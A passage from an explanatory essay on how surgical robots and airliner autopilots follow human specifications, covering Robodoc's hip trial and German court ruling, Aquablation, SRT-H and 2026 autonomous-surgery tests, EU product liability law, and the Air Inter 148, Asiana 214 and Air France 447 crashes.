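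### Robodoc

The stem of an uncemented hip implant must fit closely in a cavity in the thigh bone. Surgeons working by hand shape the cavity with rasps and reamers. The makers of Robodoc, an industrial robot with a high-speed milling cutter, expected it to cut the cavity more accurately. American surgeons first tried it on patients in 1992, and it became common in Europe.

The surgeon did most of their work before the operation, using a CT scan to choose an implant and position it in an image of the patient's bone. In the operating room, the team clamped the leg and measured the bone's position so that the robot could match the plan to it. The robot then calculated the cutter's path and followed it. The surgeon watched, and could stop the robot and finish with hand tools.

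A plan of this kind can be wrong before surgery begins, because if the patient moves during the scan, the image no longer matches the bone. *Irregular rotation and shift of computer-assisted femoral stem implantation in THA* (2003) describes a bar that staff fixed along the patient's leg to detect this movement. It adds that surgeons had still reported misplaced implants, despite the manufacturers' claims of high accuracy.

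The best evidence on how patients fared comes from a randomised trial, *Comparison of robotic-assisted and manual implantation of a primary total hip replacement* (Honl, Dierk and colleagues, 2003), which assigned 74 patients to Robodoc and 80 to manual surgery. In 13 of the 74 robotic operations (18%), the system failed and the surgeon finished by hand. When the robot did work, patients' legs differed in length by 0.18 cm on average, against 0.96 cm after manual surgery, and the implant's stem lay closer to the axis of the bone. These operations took longer, at 107 minutes against 82 for manual surgery.

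The robotic group nevertheless had more serious complications after surgery. The new hip dislocated in 11 of 61 patients (18%), compared with 3 of 80 (4%) in the manual group. Eight of the 61 had another operation because of repeated dislocation or a pronounced limp, compared with none of 78 in the manual group (excluding two with infections). In each of these operations, surgeons found a torn tendon of the gluteus medius, a muscle that steadies the hip. Honl and colleagues believed that muscle damage had caused the extra dislocations. The robotic group scored somewhat better on general measures of hip function during the first year, but there was no difference by two years.

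The figure of 61 excludes the 13 patients whose surgeons had to finish by hand. This weakens the comparison, because those patients had also been randomly assigned. But even if none of the 13 had a dislocation, the robotic rate would be 11 in 74, or 15%, about four times the manual rate.

Robodoc's plan described a cavity in a bone but left out the surrounding muscle. If Honl and colleagues are right about the cause, the plan was incomplete in a way that a robot could not correct by following it accurately. The omission was also hard to notice, because an X-ray shows how well the stem fits but not whether a tendon is torn. The surgeons saw the tears when they reopened hips that had already failed.

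Other evidence suggests that the damage was not inevitable. *No functional impairment after Robodoc total hip arthroplasty* points out that the clamp held the leg in an extreme position, which might by itself weaken the muscles that move the leg outwards. The study compared how 25 Robodoc patients and 25 conventional patients walked six months after surgery. Neither group walked normally, but the groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved the hip outwards. A study this small could miss a moderate difference, and it measured walking, whereas the worst finding of the randomised trial concerned dislocation.

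### The Robodoc ruling

German patients sued over the robot, and one case reached the country's Federal Court of Justice, the Bundesgerichtshof, which ruled on 13 June 2006 in *VI ZR 323/04*. In September 1995, a surgeon had used Robodoc to fit a woman's hip implant in an operation that lasted five and a half hours. The implant went in exactly as planned, which made it harder to blame the robot, but the operation damaged a nerve, and she had trouble with her leg and foot from then on. She sued the clinic, its medical director and the surgeon.

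The court saw no error in using the robot. Doctors may use a new method if they have responsibly compared its expected benefits and its known and suspected drawbacks with the standard treatment, and the comparison justifies using it for the patient's good. The court also accepted the lower court's finding that the surgeon had made no mistake while operating. An expert witness had explained that fitting a new hip socket can overstretch the sciatic nerve because space is tight, and that a surgeon cannot always prevent this. Robodoc milled the thigh bone, not the socket, so the robot may have played no part in the injury.

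The clinic had failed in another duty, to tell the patient enough to choose. German law leaves the choice of method mainly to the doctor, but the doctor must tell the patient about equally good alternatives with different risks. The clinic had told her about both methods, their known advantages and disadvantages, and that the robotic one was new. The court held that this was not quite enough. When doctors have not yet established all the risks of a new method, they must expressly say that unknown risks may exist, and nobody had told her this.

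The patient still lost her case, because doctors had warned her about the harm she suffered. One had explained which nerves the operation could damage and how this might affect her legs, and another mentioned nerve damage again two days before the operation. The first warning concerned the conventional method, but the court thought this made no difference. Because she had accepted the risk of nerve damage, she could not recover compensation for it on the ground that doctors should also have warned her about unknown risks.

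She also argued that the clinic should have told her that a longer operation makes nerve damage more likely. The court did not have to decide this point, but it noted that the study showing more nerve injuries with Robodoc dated from 2003, eight years after her operation. Doctors need not tell patients about mere conjecture, although with a new method a suspicion may become firm enough that they must disclose it.

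By the same reasoning, a patient with a torn tendon might have had a better case if nobody had warned her of that injury or of unknown risks. The ruling therefore gives doctors a reason to tell patients how little they know. It is less clear how much this protects patients, who can weigh a known risk against a benefit but can do little with a warning that there may be unknown ones. Buchner (2006) asked in the title of his commentary on the case, *Der Einsatz neuer medizinischer Behandlungsmethoden*, whether the answer was disclosure by the doctor or preventive control. Advance checks might at least find the unknown risk.

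### Aquablation

Aquablation treats an enlarged prostate, which can squeeze the urethra and make it hard to urinate. In the standard operation, transurethral resection, the surgeon passes an instrument up the urethra and removes the excess tissue piece by piece with an electrically heated loop. In Aquablation, the surgeon inserts a probe, locks it to a rigid arm and views the prostate on live ultrasound. On a console, the surgeon outlines the tissue to remove. The AquaBeam robot then removes the tissue inside the outline with a high-speed water jet. The surgeon runs the jet with a foot pedal and can stop it by releasing the pedal.

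The surgeon draws this plan with the patient on the table, so it has less time to go out of date than a plan made from an earlier scan. But the outline should spare the ejaculatory ducts and the small ridge where they open into the urethra. If the surgeon misreads the image and draws the line across them, the jet will cut there. Ultrasound shows the cutting as it happens, but the cutting is over quickly.

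*WATER* (Gilling, Barber and colleagues, 2018) compared Aquablation with transurethral resection, the standard operation, in 181 men at 17 sites in four countries. About twice as many men were assigned to the robot as to the standard operation. Neither the men nor the doctors who examined them afterwards knew which operation each man had received. The jet took 4 minutes on average to remove the tissue, while surgeons using the heated loop took 27. The whole operation lasted about as long either way, because setting up and drawing the plan used most of the time the jet saved.

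Symptoms improved about equally. The average score on the standard 35-point scale fell by 16.9 points after Aquablation and 15.1 after resection. This showed that Aquablation was not meaningfully worse, but not that it was better. On the trial's main safety measure, 26% of men had a qualifying complication after Aquablation, compared with 42% after resection. Almost all of this difference came from lasting but medically minor harm, mainly to ejaculation. Among sexually active men, 10% lost the ability to ejaculate after Aquablation and 36% after resection. More serious complications were about equally common in both groups.

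The trial compared two complete operations, so it cannot show whether the plan was responsible for this. Gilling and colleagues think more accurate targeting may be the reason. A surgeon who draws an outline decides once, with the whole organ in view, what to leave alone, instead of deciding again with every stroke of a loop. But the jet also uses no heat and removed less tissue, which could explain the result too. Three months later the prostate had shrunk by 31%, compared with 44% after resection. The robot's manufacturer, Procept BioRobotics, supported the preparation of the paper, and several of the authors had financial ties to the company.

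The water jet uses no heat and so does not seal blood vessels. The surgeon must stop the bleeding after the robot has finished, either with an electric current or by inflating a small balloon. Haemoglobin fell from 14.9 to 13.0 grams per decilitre after Aquablation and from 14.7 to 13.7 after resection, which suggests that the Aquablation patients lost more blood. One of them needed a transfusion. Stopping the bleeding is an example of the leftover tasks that Bainbridge described, because it remains the surgeon's job after the cutting has been automated.

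The skill the surgeon needs also changes, from handling a cutting loop to reading an ultrasound image. Each additional gram of prostate added about 0.3 minutes of cutting with resection, but only 0.04 with the jet. The machine thus does most of the extra work on a large prostate, the kind of case that would give a surgeon the most practice by hand. The trial did not examine whether surgeons who regularly use the jet can still do a good resection when the jet breaks down.

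### SRT-H

In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a robot a much less exact kind of specification. Their system, developed at Johns Hopkins University with partners, controls a da Vinci robot through two neural networks that communicate in short English sentences. It clips and cuts the two tubes that attach the gallbladder, a part of gallbladder removal that the researchers divided into 17 steps.

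According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, the upper network plans by taking in the five latest camera images every three seconds. It produces a sentence naming the next task, such as grabbing the gallbladder, a sentence giving a correction, such as moving the right arm to the right, and a yes-or-no flag for whether a correction is needed. The lower network receives the camera images along with the correction if the flag is on, or the task if it is off. It then produces roughly the next two seconds of arm movement.

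To teach the system to recover from mistakes, the people recording the training examples deliberately put the robot into bad positions, such as a missed grasp, and then showed how to get out of them, according to the project page for *SRT-H* (2025). The lower network learned from these recordings which movements go with which correction. In one test, the clip applier moved to clip both tubes at once, and the planner corrected it so that it clipped only one.

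Because the instructions are in ordinary language, a person can give them instead of the planner. The Robot Report gives the examples "grab the gallbladder head" and "move the left arm a bit to the left". A surgeon can therefore name a whole step when the operation is going well, or a single movement when it is not.

Recovery matters because small failure rates add up over a long procedure. If each of 17 steps succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, and the robot could not recover from a failure, the chance of finishing would be

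0.95¹⁷ ≈ 0.42

or well under half. SRT-H completed all 17 steps on each of eight pig gallbladders that it had not met in training. People loaded the clips and changed the tools but did not otherwise help. It took about 41% longer than an expert surgeon. The planner chose the right task 97% of the time and set the flag correctly 95% of the time, but picked the right correction only 70% of the time. Presumably it could often make up for a poor correction when it looked again three seconds later.

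Eight successes in a row do not rule out a high failure rate. Even if the true rate were 31%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing them. The organs were also outside the body, where they did not bleed or move with the animal's breathing. In one test the researchers added red dye to imitate blood, and the system still worked, but dye does not keep flowing and hide a cut vessel as blood can.

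In the eight tests, nobody had to specify anything once the robot had started. A surgeon supervising such a robot on a patient would watch the camera image, much as at a da Vinci console, but would have to put each correction into words. This is slow, and an instruction like "a bit to the left" leaves the robot to determine the distance. Verbal corrections are fine when a clip applier has stopped in the wrong place but useless once the scissors have begun to close on the wrong tube, so the surgeon would also need a way to stop the arms or take them over directly.

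Better instructions may not help much if the robot cannot carry them out. *SutureBot* (2025) tested a similar two-level design on stitching a practice pad. In one comparison, the robot did about as well with the planner's instructions as with a person's. A human supervisor who could only give instructions therefore did not make up for the weaknesses of the network that moved the arms.

### Tests in 2026

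Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, tested a learned system in live animals. They attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary keyhole instruments, recorded 849 demonstrations of removing the appendix from rabbits, and trained a network to do the same with two robot arms. They then tried it on four other rabbits. The surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control, and pressed a key to tell the system the current phase of the operation: approaching to grasp, lifting, approaching to cut, or cutting. He could take back control at any time.

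The robot removed the appendix in three of the four rabbits, taking between 15 and 34 seconds. In the fourth, a safety limit on the arm's joints stopped the robot at the handover, before the network could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four animals survived the week of observation. The researchers monitored how far each instrument strayed from its entry point in the abdominal wall, and 5 mm was the limit for stopping the robot. The distance never exceeded 0.84 mm under the network's control, and every reading over the limit that day came while a person was controlling the arms remotely.

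The keypress specifies very little, but the system depends on it. The researchers had hoped that software would recognise the phase from the camera image. In simulation, 81% of runs reached the tissue and closed on it without a safety violation when the system was given the correct phase, but only 25% did when it used such an estimate. In the live rabbits, the software agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time, which the researchers attributed to the change of camera. The planner in SRT-H was far more accurate, but its developers tested it on organs and images much like those it had learned from. A surgeon who pressed the wrong key would be making a mode error, and the simulation suggests that this could make the robot much more likely to fail.

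To avoid relying solely on the surgeon's reactions to prevent a burn, Yee and colleagues let the robot switch on the electric cutting current only if five conditions held. Two of these were that the jaws of the cutting instrument were closed and that the operator had released a lock. Bainbridge proposed this remedy for failures too fast for a person to catch.

Simpler jobs, such as holding the camera, may reach hospitals sooner. *Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance* (2026) describes a camera that follows instructions given in words, tested on an artificial model of the body. It carried out the command to stop in ten of ten attempts and the command to level the horizon in five of ten. The paper does not give the reaction time for stopping, which a surgeon would most need to know. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes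 a system that controlled the camera throughout complete operations on living subjects. It gave a better view than a human assistant did, and the reported workload was lower.

Machine-learning systems that do the cutting have not yet reached patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026, notes that there are no clinical studies of autonomous surgical AI in people, and Nordqvist (2026) described the same situation in September in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*. Curl (2026) explains in *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough* that human surgeons remotely controlled the humanoid robots that operated on two pigs in July, although some headlines suggest the robots acted on their own.

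### What an injured patient can claim

A patient injured by a surgical robot in the European Union may have two kinds of claim. One is against the surgeon or hospital, under national law, for careless treatment or for failing to explain the risks, as in the Robodoc case. The other is against the manufacturer for a defective product, and it doesn't require the patient to show that anyone was careless.

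The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive and changes the rules for claims against manufacturers. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original wording, "after 9 December", would have left products launched on that day under neither law, but a correction in May 2026 closed the gap. Robots already on the market by 8 December stay under the old law, so for some years a robot's launch date may affect whether a patient's claim succeeds.

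The new directive counts software as a product, so it covers planning programs and trained networks even when a company sells them without a robot. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider, among other things, the product's design, instructions, foreseeable uses and any effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect is in software, including updates, that the manufacturer still controls.

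The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. This would be hard if the robot relied on a neural network, but the directive makes it easier. Once the patient has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose the evidence it holds, such as the robot's logs. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary use. A water jet cutting well outside the surgeon's line would probably count as such a malfunction.

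If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect or its link to the harm is likely, and the court must then presume it. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may exclude this defence in some circumstances. The maker of a robot like Robodoc might have used this defence against claims over muscle damage in the early years.

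The directive leaves the surgeon's own duty of care to national law. It makes manufacturers, importers and others in the supply chain liable, but not a surgeon who merely uses the robot. A hospital could be liable under it if the hospital built a robot for its own use or substantially modified one without the manufacturer's involvement. When a defect and a surgeon's mistake together cause the injury, the surgeon's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. This helps keep the surgeon from becoming a moral crumple zone, at least for compensation.

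The new rules help patients least when the robot works properly but the plan is wrong. If a surgeon draws the line through the ejaculatory ducts and the jet follows it, the patient may be unable to show a defect, unless the display or the instructions made the mistake easy. Without a defect, he must prove that the surgeon fell below the professional standard, and he must do so without the directive's presumptions. If the surgeon drew the line with proper care, explained the risk beforehand and used a machine without defects, the patient will probably bear the loss, as the woman in the Robodoc case did.

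## Two crashes that began with the wrong autopilot setting

An airline pilot who gives the autopilot the wrong instruction makes the same kind of mistake as a surgeon who draws the cutting line in the wrong place, because the aircraft will follow the instruction accurately. In 1992 an Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, probably because its captain had set the wrong kind of descent by mistake. In 2013 a Boeing 777 hit a seawall at San Francisco after its pilot unknowingly stopped the automatic system from controlling its speed. Investigators found no fault in the equipment that controlled either aircraft, though they could not completely rule one out at Strasbourg.

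### How a pilot instructs an autopilot

A pilot sets the autopilot's goals on a panel below the windscreen. He chooses a mode, which determines what the autopilot will control, such as heading, altitude or rate of descent, and enters a target number. He then checks which modes are active on the mode display, a row of short labels on the screen in front of him. The number's meaning depends on the mode, just as "30" on a road sign means different speeds in miles and kilometres per hour.

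An A320 pilot could specify a descent as a rate in feet per minute (vertical speed mode) or as a slope in degrees (flight path angle mode). The same knob set both values, and the same small window displayed them. A separate button in the middle of the panel switched between the modes. According to *Airbus A320-111*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a slope of 3.3 degrees appeared in the window as "-3.3" and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33". The window also showed the active mode, but in letters about a third the size of the figures.

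The layout made it easy to forget to set the mode. The French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) observes that people in a hurry skip steps that do not directly produce the result they want. Pilots started a descent by turning and pulling the knob. The mode button was some distance from the knob, and pressing it beforehand did not itself make the aircraft descend.

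Pilots have two ways to catch such a slip. Airbus taught them to check every setting on the main flight display, where a new mode appeared inside a white box for ten seconds. But in 1992 that display did not show the chosen rate or angle of descent, so the check was incomplete for this setting. Airlines also require callouts, in which a pilot says each change aloud so that the other pilot can check it.

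### Air Inter 148

Air Inter flight 148 left Lyon for Strasbourg on the evening of 20 January 1992 with 96 people on board. The captain planned to descend along a radio beam to one end of the runway, then circle to land from the other. When the controller warned him that he might have to wait for three departing aircraft, he switched to another approach, which he had wanted to avoid because it meant flying away from the airport and turning back. This approach had no beam to guide the descent, so the crew had to set the slope themselves. The chart gave a gradient of 5.5%, which the captain converted to an angle of 3.3 degrees. The exact figure is about 3.15 degrees, but the difference was too small to matter.

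To shorten the detour, the controller gave the crew headings towards the final approach. On the A320, heading mode is paired with vertical speed, while track mode, which follows a path over the ground, is paired with flight path angle. Air Inter's procedure was to switch to track and flight path angle before the final turn. The captain may have put this off because heading mode made the controller's instructions easier to follow. His turn was too tight, the co-pilot told him so twice, and both men concentrated on lining up with the runway.

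The captain began the descent at the right place, but the aircraft was soon sinking at 3,300 feet per minute. The rate he needed depends on how fast the aircraft is moving over the ground:

rate of descent = ground speed × tan(angle)

A ground speed of 150 knots is about 15,190 feet per minute, and the tangent of 3.3 degrees is about 0.0577. The aircraft should therefore have been descending at about 876 feet per minute, or a setting of "-9" in vertical speed mode, but it sank nearly four times as fast.

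The descent started from 5,000 feet and lasted just under a minute. At the intended rate, the aircraft would still have been above 4,000 feet at the end, well clear of the 2,710-foot mountain. Instead it hit the slope at 2,620 feet, killing 87 people.

The Commission of Investigation could not establish for certain why the aircraft descended so fast, but it thought two explanations "quite probable". The first is a mode error, in which the captain believed he was setting an angle after forgetting to press the mode button or pressing an identical button nearby. The second is a specification error, in which he knew he was in vertical speed mode but dialled 33 out of habit because he had announced 3.3 in his briefing. The FAA's account calls the mix-up "highly probable", which is stronger than the original report's wording.

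The commission considered a fault in the panel very improbable, although eight months after the crash the panel of another A320 passed wrong values to its autopilot three times. The commission estimated that such faults occurred about once in a million flying hours, and that cases in which a crew took some time to notice they were in the wrong descent mode were about ten times as common.

Part of the uncertainty arose because the recorders were not designed to store what the pilots had set on the panel or what their screens showed. Fire destroyed the main flight data recorder, but a second recorder survived. The investigators could reconstruct in detail how the aircraft had moved, but had to infer what the captain had set it to do. To tell whether an error came from the person or the machine, investigators need a record of the instruction as much as a record of the result.

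### Why the crew did not notice

The pilots had plenty of evidence that something was wrong. The nose was unusually low, the altimeter reading was falling quickly, and the vertical speed reading was amber for about the last 40 seconds. With 28 seconds left, the captain noticed that the aircraft was going too fast and extended the airbrakes without asking why it had sped up. Twelve seconds later he remarked that they would have to watch the descent, but the co-pilot was talking about the runway alignment, and neither of them pursued the remark or tried to pull up.

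No alarm sounded because the autopilot was following the setting on the panel. The flight director uses a pair of crossed bars to show the pilot how to steer to meet the autopilot's targets. The bars were centred, which normally means that all is well. No alarm could detect that the captain had meant 3.3 degrees, because the setting was the only record of his intention. A programmer who gives a coding agent a vague instruction has a similar problem.

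The crew could still have checked the aircraft's height against the chart. Nine nautical miles from the radio beacon, about 18 seconds before impact, they were about 550 feet below the minimum height for that point. They should have called out the height there, but neither pilot did. They had also left out many of the callouts that Air Inter required for mode changes. The two had never met before that day, and witnesses described the atmosphere between them as cool.

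The pilots were also new to the A320. The captain had flown it for 162 hours and the co-pilot for 61, after years on aircraft with 1960s technology. Its vertical speed needle stopped at 2,000 feet per minute, and beyond that pilots had to read the rate from two digits. The commission thought the pilots' unfamiliarity with this instrument mattered more than its design, though the commission also wanted a more noticeable warning.

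An alarm that did not depend on the autopilot settings might have saved them. A ground proximity warning system measures how quickly the aircraft is approaching the ground and sounds an alarm if it is too close. About 95% of the world's large airliners had one, as the FAA notes, but French rules did not require it. Air Inter had left it out after trials in the 1970s produced many false alarms. In a simulation for the inquiry, the first useful warning came 18 seconds before impact. Pilots typically took 5 to 6 seconds to react, and the autopilot would have needed about 7 to stop the descent:

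6 + 7 = 13 seconds, which is less than 18

The commission refused to conclude that the alarm would have prevented the crash. At one large airline, crews continued the approach after 60% of about 300 such warnings. An older system might already have sounded falsely for two minutes on this approach, and the pilots would then probably have ignored the real warning too. But this alarm alerted two other crews to a similar mistake, and the system gives pilots a good chance if they trust it.

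Air Inter fitted the alarm to its whole fleet in 1992 and stopped pairing two pilots who were new to the A320. The panel display also changed, so a descent of 3,300 feet per minute now appears as "-3300". The new display is probably the best of these remedies for this mistake. It helps both a pilot who has forgotten the mode and one who has dialled a remembered number, even when nobody makes a callout.

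### What the French courts decided

Both pilots died, so the defendants were people who had not been in the cockpit: Bernard Ziegler, Airbus's former technical director; two former civil aviation officials; two Air Inter officials; and an air traffic controller. The criminal court in Colmar heard arguments about the aircraft's design, the pilots' inexperience and the controller's conduct, according to Business Insurance's *Court finds Airbus, Air France liable for 1992 crash* (2006).

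The court acquitted all six in November 2006, more than 14 years after the crash, but held Airbus and Air France, the parent company of Air Inter, civilly liable for damages. The victims' families, Airbus and the prosecutor appealed, according to Business Insurance's *French prosecutors launch air crash appeal* (2006). The appeal court in Colmar then cleared Airbus and Ziegler of liability, according to Aviation Week's *French Appeals Court Clears Airbus From 1992 Crash Liability*. The Cour d'appel de Paris (2026), however, convicted Airbus and Air France over the later crash of Air France flight 447.

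FlightGlobal reported that the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation welcomed the acquittals and said the trial had been unnecessary. AviationPros' *French Court Says Airbus, Air France Liable for Damages in 1992 Crash* notes that the reason for the rapid descent was still unclear when the trial ended. That made the prosecution's case difficult, because it is hard to convict a designer of causing a pilot's mistake when nobody can prove what the mistake was.

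### Asiana 214

The Boeing 777 has an autopilot that steers and an autothrottle that adjusts the engines. Each has its own modes, and a change to one can alter what the other does. On 6 July 2013, the pilot flying Asiana Airlines flight 214 from Seoul misunderstood how the two interacted.

The trainee was a captain with more than 10,000 hours of experience but only 33 on the 777. The captain beside him was supervising a trainee for the first time. The weather was clear, but the radio beam that normally guides the descent into San Francisco was out of service. Outside a simulator, the trainee had never landed a 777 without such a beam, and he later said he had felt stressed.

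The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the crash in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). Air traffic control had asked the crew to maintain their speed until five nautical miles from the runway, and at that point the aircraft was well above the correct path. To descend faster, the trainee selected flight level change, a mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude the pilot has set on the panel. Less than a minute earlier, he had set 3,000 feet, the altitude to climb to if they abandoned the landing. The aircraft was already below that, so it began to climb.

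The trainee disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it leaves the levers where the pilot puts them and does not control the speed. He then lowered the nose, and the aircraft descended with its engines idling and only the pilots to keep it from slowing down.

The plane climbed because the pilot had set a target altitude for another purpose and forgotten it, which was a specification error. When he moved the levers to stop the climb, he unknowingly switched the autothrottle to HOLD, and it stopped controlling speed. Leaving the levers at idle after that was a mode error.

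The NTSB investigator Roger Cox explained in HindSight (2014) that the word HOLD appeared in green on a display in front of each pilot. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed it. The trainee had not called out his choice of flight level change, and the instructor was probably busy with the flaps. Cox and his colleague William Bramble told a Flight Safety Foundation meeting that the trainee expected the autothrottle to take over again after he moved the levers. He also believed it would always keep the aircraft above a minimum safe speed. The autothrottle did have a function that activated it when the speed fell too low, but this function did not work in HOLD.

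The crew nearly restored the speed control by accident. With the autopilot off, having both pilots' flight directors off at the same time would have made the autothrottle hold the approach speed of 137 knots again. Asiana's pilots informally did this on some approaches, although the NTSB's slides on *Operational Factors* say that Boeing's manuals did not mention it. On this flight, at least one flight director was always on.

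The aircraft passed through the following heights on its way down:

| Height | State of the aircraft | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 500 feet | Slightly above the correct path, at 137 knots and slowing. Descending at 1,200 feet per minute instead of about 700 | Continued the approach without the required callout |
| About 200 feet | Too low and too slow | Became aware of both problems but did not abandon the landing |
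| 90 feet | 110 knots | The instructor called out "speed" |
| Below 100 feet | Too little speed and height to climb away | Added power and tried to abandon the landing |

The tail struck the seawall at 106 knots, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 777-28EER HL7742, Saturday 6 July 2013*. Three of the 307 people on board died.

At 500 feet the airspeed was exactly right but falling toward a dangerous level, so a glance at it would have been misleading. The idle thrust and the fast descent were better signs of trouble, and under Asiana's rules either was reason to abandon the landing. Bramble said the instructor took about 17 seconds to detect the low speed and the trainee at least 24. Both thought the autothrottle was controlling the speed, so they looked at other things.

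The trainee had also not adjusted the trim, which relieves the pilot of holding a constant force on the control column. He was already pulling with 15 to 20 pounds of force at the correct speed, so he was less likely to notice from the extra pull that the aircraft was slowing. He had come from the A320, on which he had not trimmed by hand.

The pilots were slow to act as well as slow to notice. At around 200 feet, with the aircraft visibly too low and too slow, neither pilot acted for 11 seconds, as AIN's *Asiana 214* reports from the NTSB hearing. Each apparently believed that the other was responsible for abandoning the landing. A low-speed alert sounded about 11 seconds before impact, but it was meant to prevent a stall at cruising height, where a crew can trade height for speed while the engines respond. Close to the ground, the alert needs to come sooner.

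### How investigators divided the causes

The two inquiries treated blame differently. The French commission said it did not aim to apportion blame, and listed in no particular order the reasons the crew failed to notice the descent. These included poor cross-checking, the late change of plan, the displays and the missing ground alarm. The commission acknowledged the pilots' mistakes but argued that no amount of training can guarantee careful checking on every flight. A control that makes a dangerous mix-up easy is therefore a problem even if a careful crew would catch it. Many pilots had made this type of mistake while training on the A320.

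The NTSB attributed the crash to four failures by the crew: managing the descent badly, unintentionally switching off the speed control, not monitoring the speed, and abandoning the landing too late. It listed as contributing factors the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately, as well as poor communication, gaps in the trainee's preparation, weak supervision and fatigue. In its discussion of safety issues, it added that Asiana's policy had given its pilots little practice at flying by hand.

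*Pilot mismanagement cause of Flight 214 crash* (2014), an Associated Press report in Wings Magazine, called even this limited criticism of the manufacturer an "unusual step". A reader who stops at the NTSB's probable cause learns only about the pilots. That is how someone can end up in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, although these pilots had far more control over the outcome than the operators at Three Mile Island.

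Asiana and Boeing disagreed about the crash before the NTSB reached its conclusions. Asiana accepted that its crew had failed to maintain a safe speed, but also blamed the aircraft. AIN's *Asiana Critical of Boeing 777’s Autothrottle Design* (2014) reports that the airline said the aircraft gave inadequate warning that the autothrottle had stopped controlling the speed. According to KQED, the airline also criticised inconsistencies in the automation's logic and said the low-speed alert had come too late to help. Boeing argued that the aircraft had worked as designed and that the crew should have abandoned the approach. John Cashman, a retired Boeing test pilot, had testified at an earlier hearing that an autothrottle in HOLD would not start controlling the speed again on its own. According to the Lincoln Daily News, this was consistent with Boeing's philosophy of leaving the pilot in charge.

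HOLD was on the display, so Asiana overstated its case when it said that nothing had indicated the change. But the label was of little use to pilots who didn't know what it meant, and there is good evidence that many did not. Robert Sumwalt, a member of the NTSB, said that an FAA test pilot had not understood the feature on the Boeing 787, which has a similar autothrottle. FlightGlobal reported that the head of training at a large 777 operator thought the feature was not "widely known at all". Cox replied at the hearing that Boeing's wide-body aircraft had used the same logic since the early 1980s. That long record shows that the logic seldom leads to a crash, but pilots may still misunderstand it.

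Asiana was partly responsible for this ignorance. One of its ground instructors knew that the autothrottle would not engage automatically in HOLD and said he had warned a class that included the trainee. He called this an anomaly, although Boeing had designed it that way. Cox said that the airline neither changed its manuals nor asked Boeing for an explanation.

The evidence supports Asiana's complaint about the design and Boeing's complaint about the crew. A pilot could reasonably misunderstand HOLD, but he could still read the airspeed and see that the thrust levers were at idle. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to require Boeing to develop better training on the autothrottle's modes and airlines to give it to their 777 pilots. It also called for a low-speed alert suited to landing, which could warn a crew even if they had misunderstood the mode.

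## Air France 447: control handed back without warning, and the 2026 verdict

At Strasbourg and San Francisco, the pilots had set the automatic systems wrongly. On 1 June 2009, the autopilot on Air France flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris disconnected by itself, leaving two copilots to fly by hand, at night and in cloud, with false speed readings. Four minutes and 23 seconds later, the Airbus A330 hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. In May 2026, a Paris court convicted Airbus and Air France of manslaughter.

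### Normal law and alternate law

Airbus calls the set of rules by which a fly-by-wire computer interprets the stick a control law. The BEA's *Final Report* (2012), by France's air accident investigators, describes the laws of the A330. In normal law, moving the stick sideways asks for a rate of roll, and moving it forwards or back asks for a load factor:

load factor = lift ÷ weight

In level flight the load factor, the ratio of lift to weight, is 1. Pulling the stick back commands more lift than the aircraft weighs, so the flight path curves upwards. When the pilot releases the stick, the computers bring the load factor back to about 1, and the aircraft continues in roughly its new direction.

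The computers also limit what the pilot can command. A wing produces more lift as the angle at which it meets the air, called the angle of attack, increases up to a point. Beyond that, the airflow breaks away from the wing, lift falls and the aircraft stalls. To recover, the pilot must lower the nose to reduce the angle. In normal law, the computers keep the angle below the stalling point, so an A330 cannot stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back.

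In alternate law, the stick still commands a load factor, but the pilot loses some protections. Flight 447 entered a version called alternate 2B, which has no stall protection. In this version the stick moves the roll controls directly, so the pilot feels a difference when he banks the aircraft, but hardly any when he raises or lowers the nose, the movement for which he has lost stall protection.

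Older aircraft also give a pilot a cue that speed is falling, because he has to pull harder and harder to hold his altitude. An A330 in alternate law doesn't give this cue, because its computers raise the nose to maintain the load factor. With too little thrust, it would slow down until it stalled, even if nobody touched the stick. The BEA thought the missing cue could have contributed to the crew's failure to recognise the stall.

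The flight control computers switch to alternate law when they can no longer rely on the airspeed. They get airspeed from Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. The A330 has three, and the computers normally use the middle reading. They drop a reading that strays too far from the others, and if the remaining two disagree, they switch. They also switch if the speed they are using falls by more than 30 knots in one second. The switch is sensible because a protection that worked from false speeds could endanger the aircraft, but pilots lose that protection just when their own speed displays are unreliable.

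### The flight

The captain left the cockpit to rest at around 2:02 UTC. He had implicitly made the right-hand copilot his deputy, although that copilot had 807 hours on the type and the left-hand copilot had 4,479. The right-hand copilot was flying while the other monitored. He had wanted to climb above the storm clouds ahead, but the air was too warm for the aircraft to go much higher. At 2:08 the copilots turned slightly left, probably to avoid clouds on the radar. Ice crystals then probably blocked the probes.

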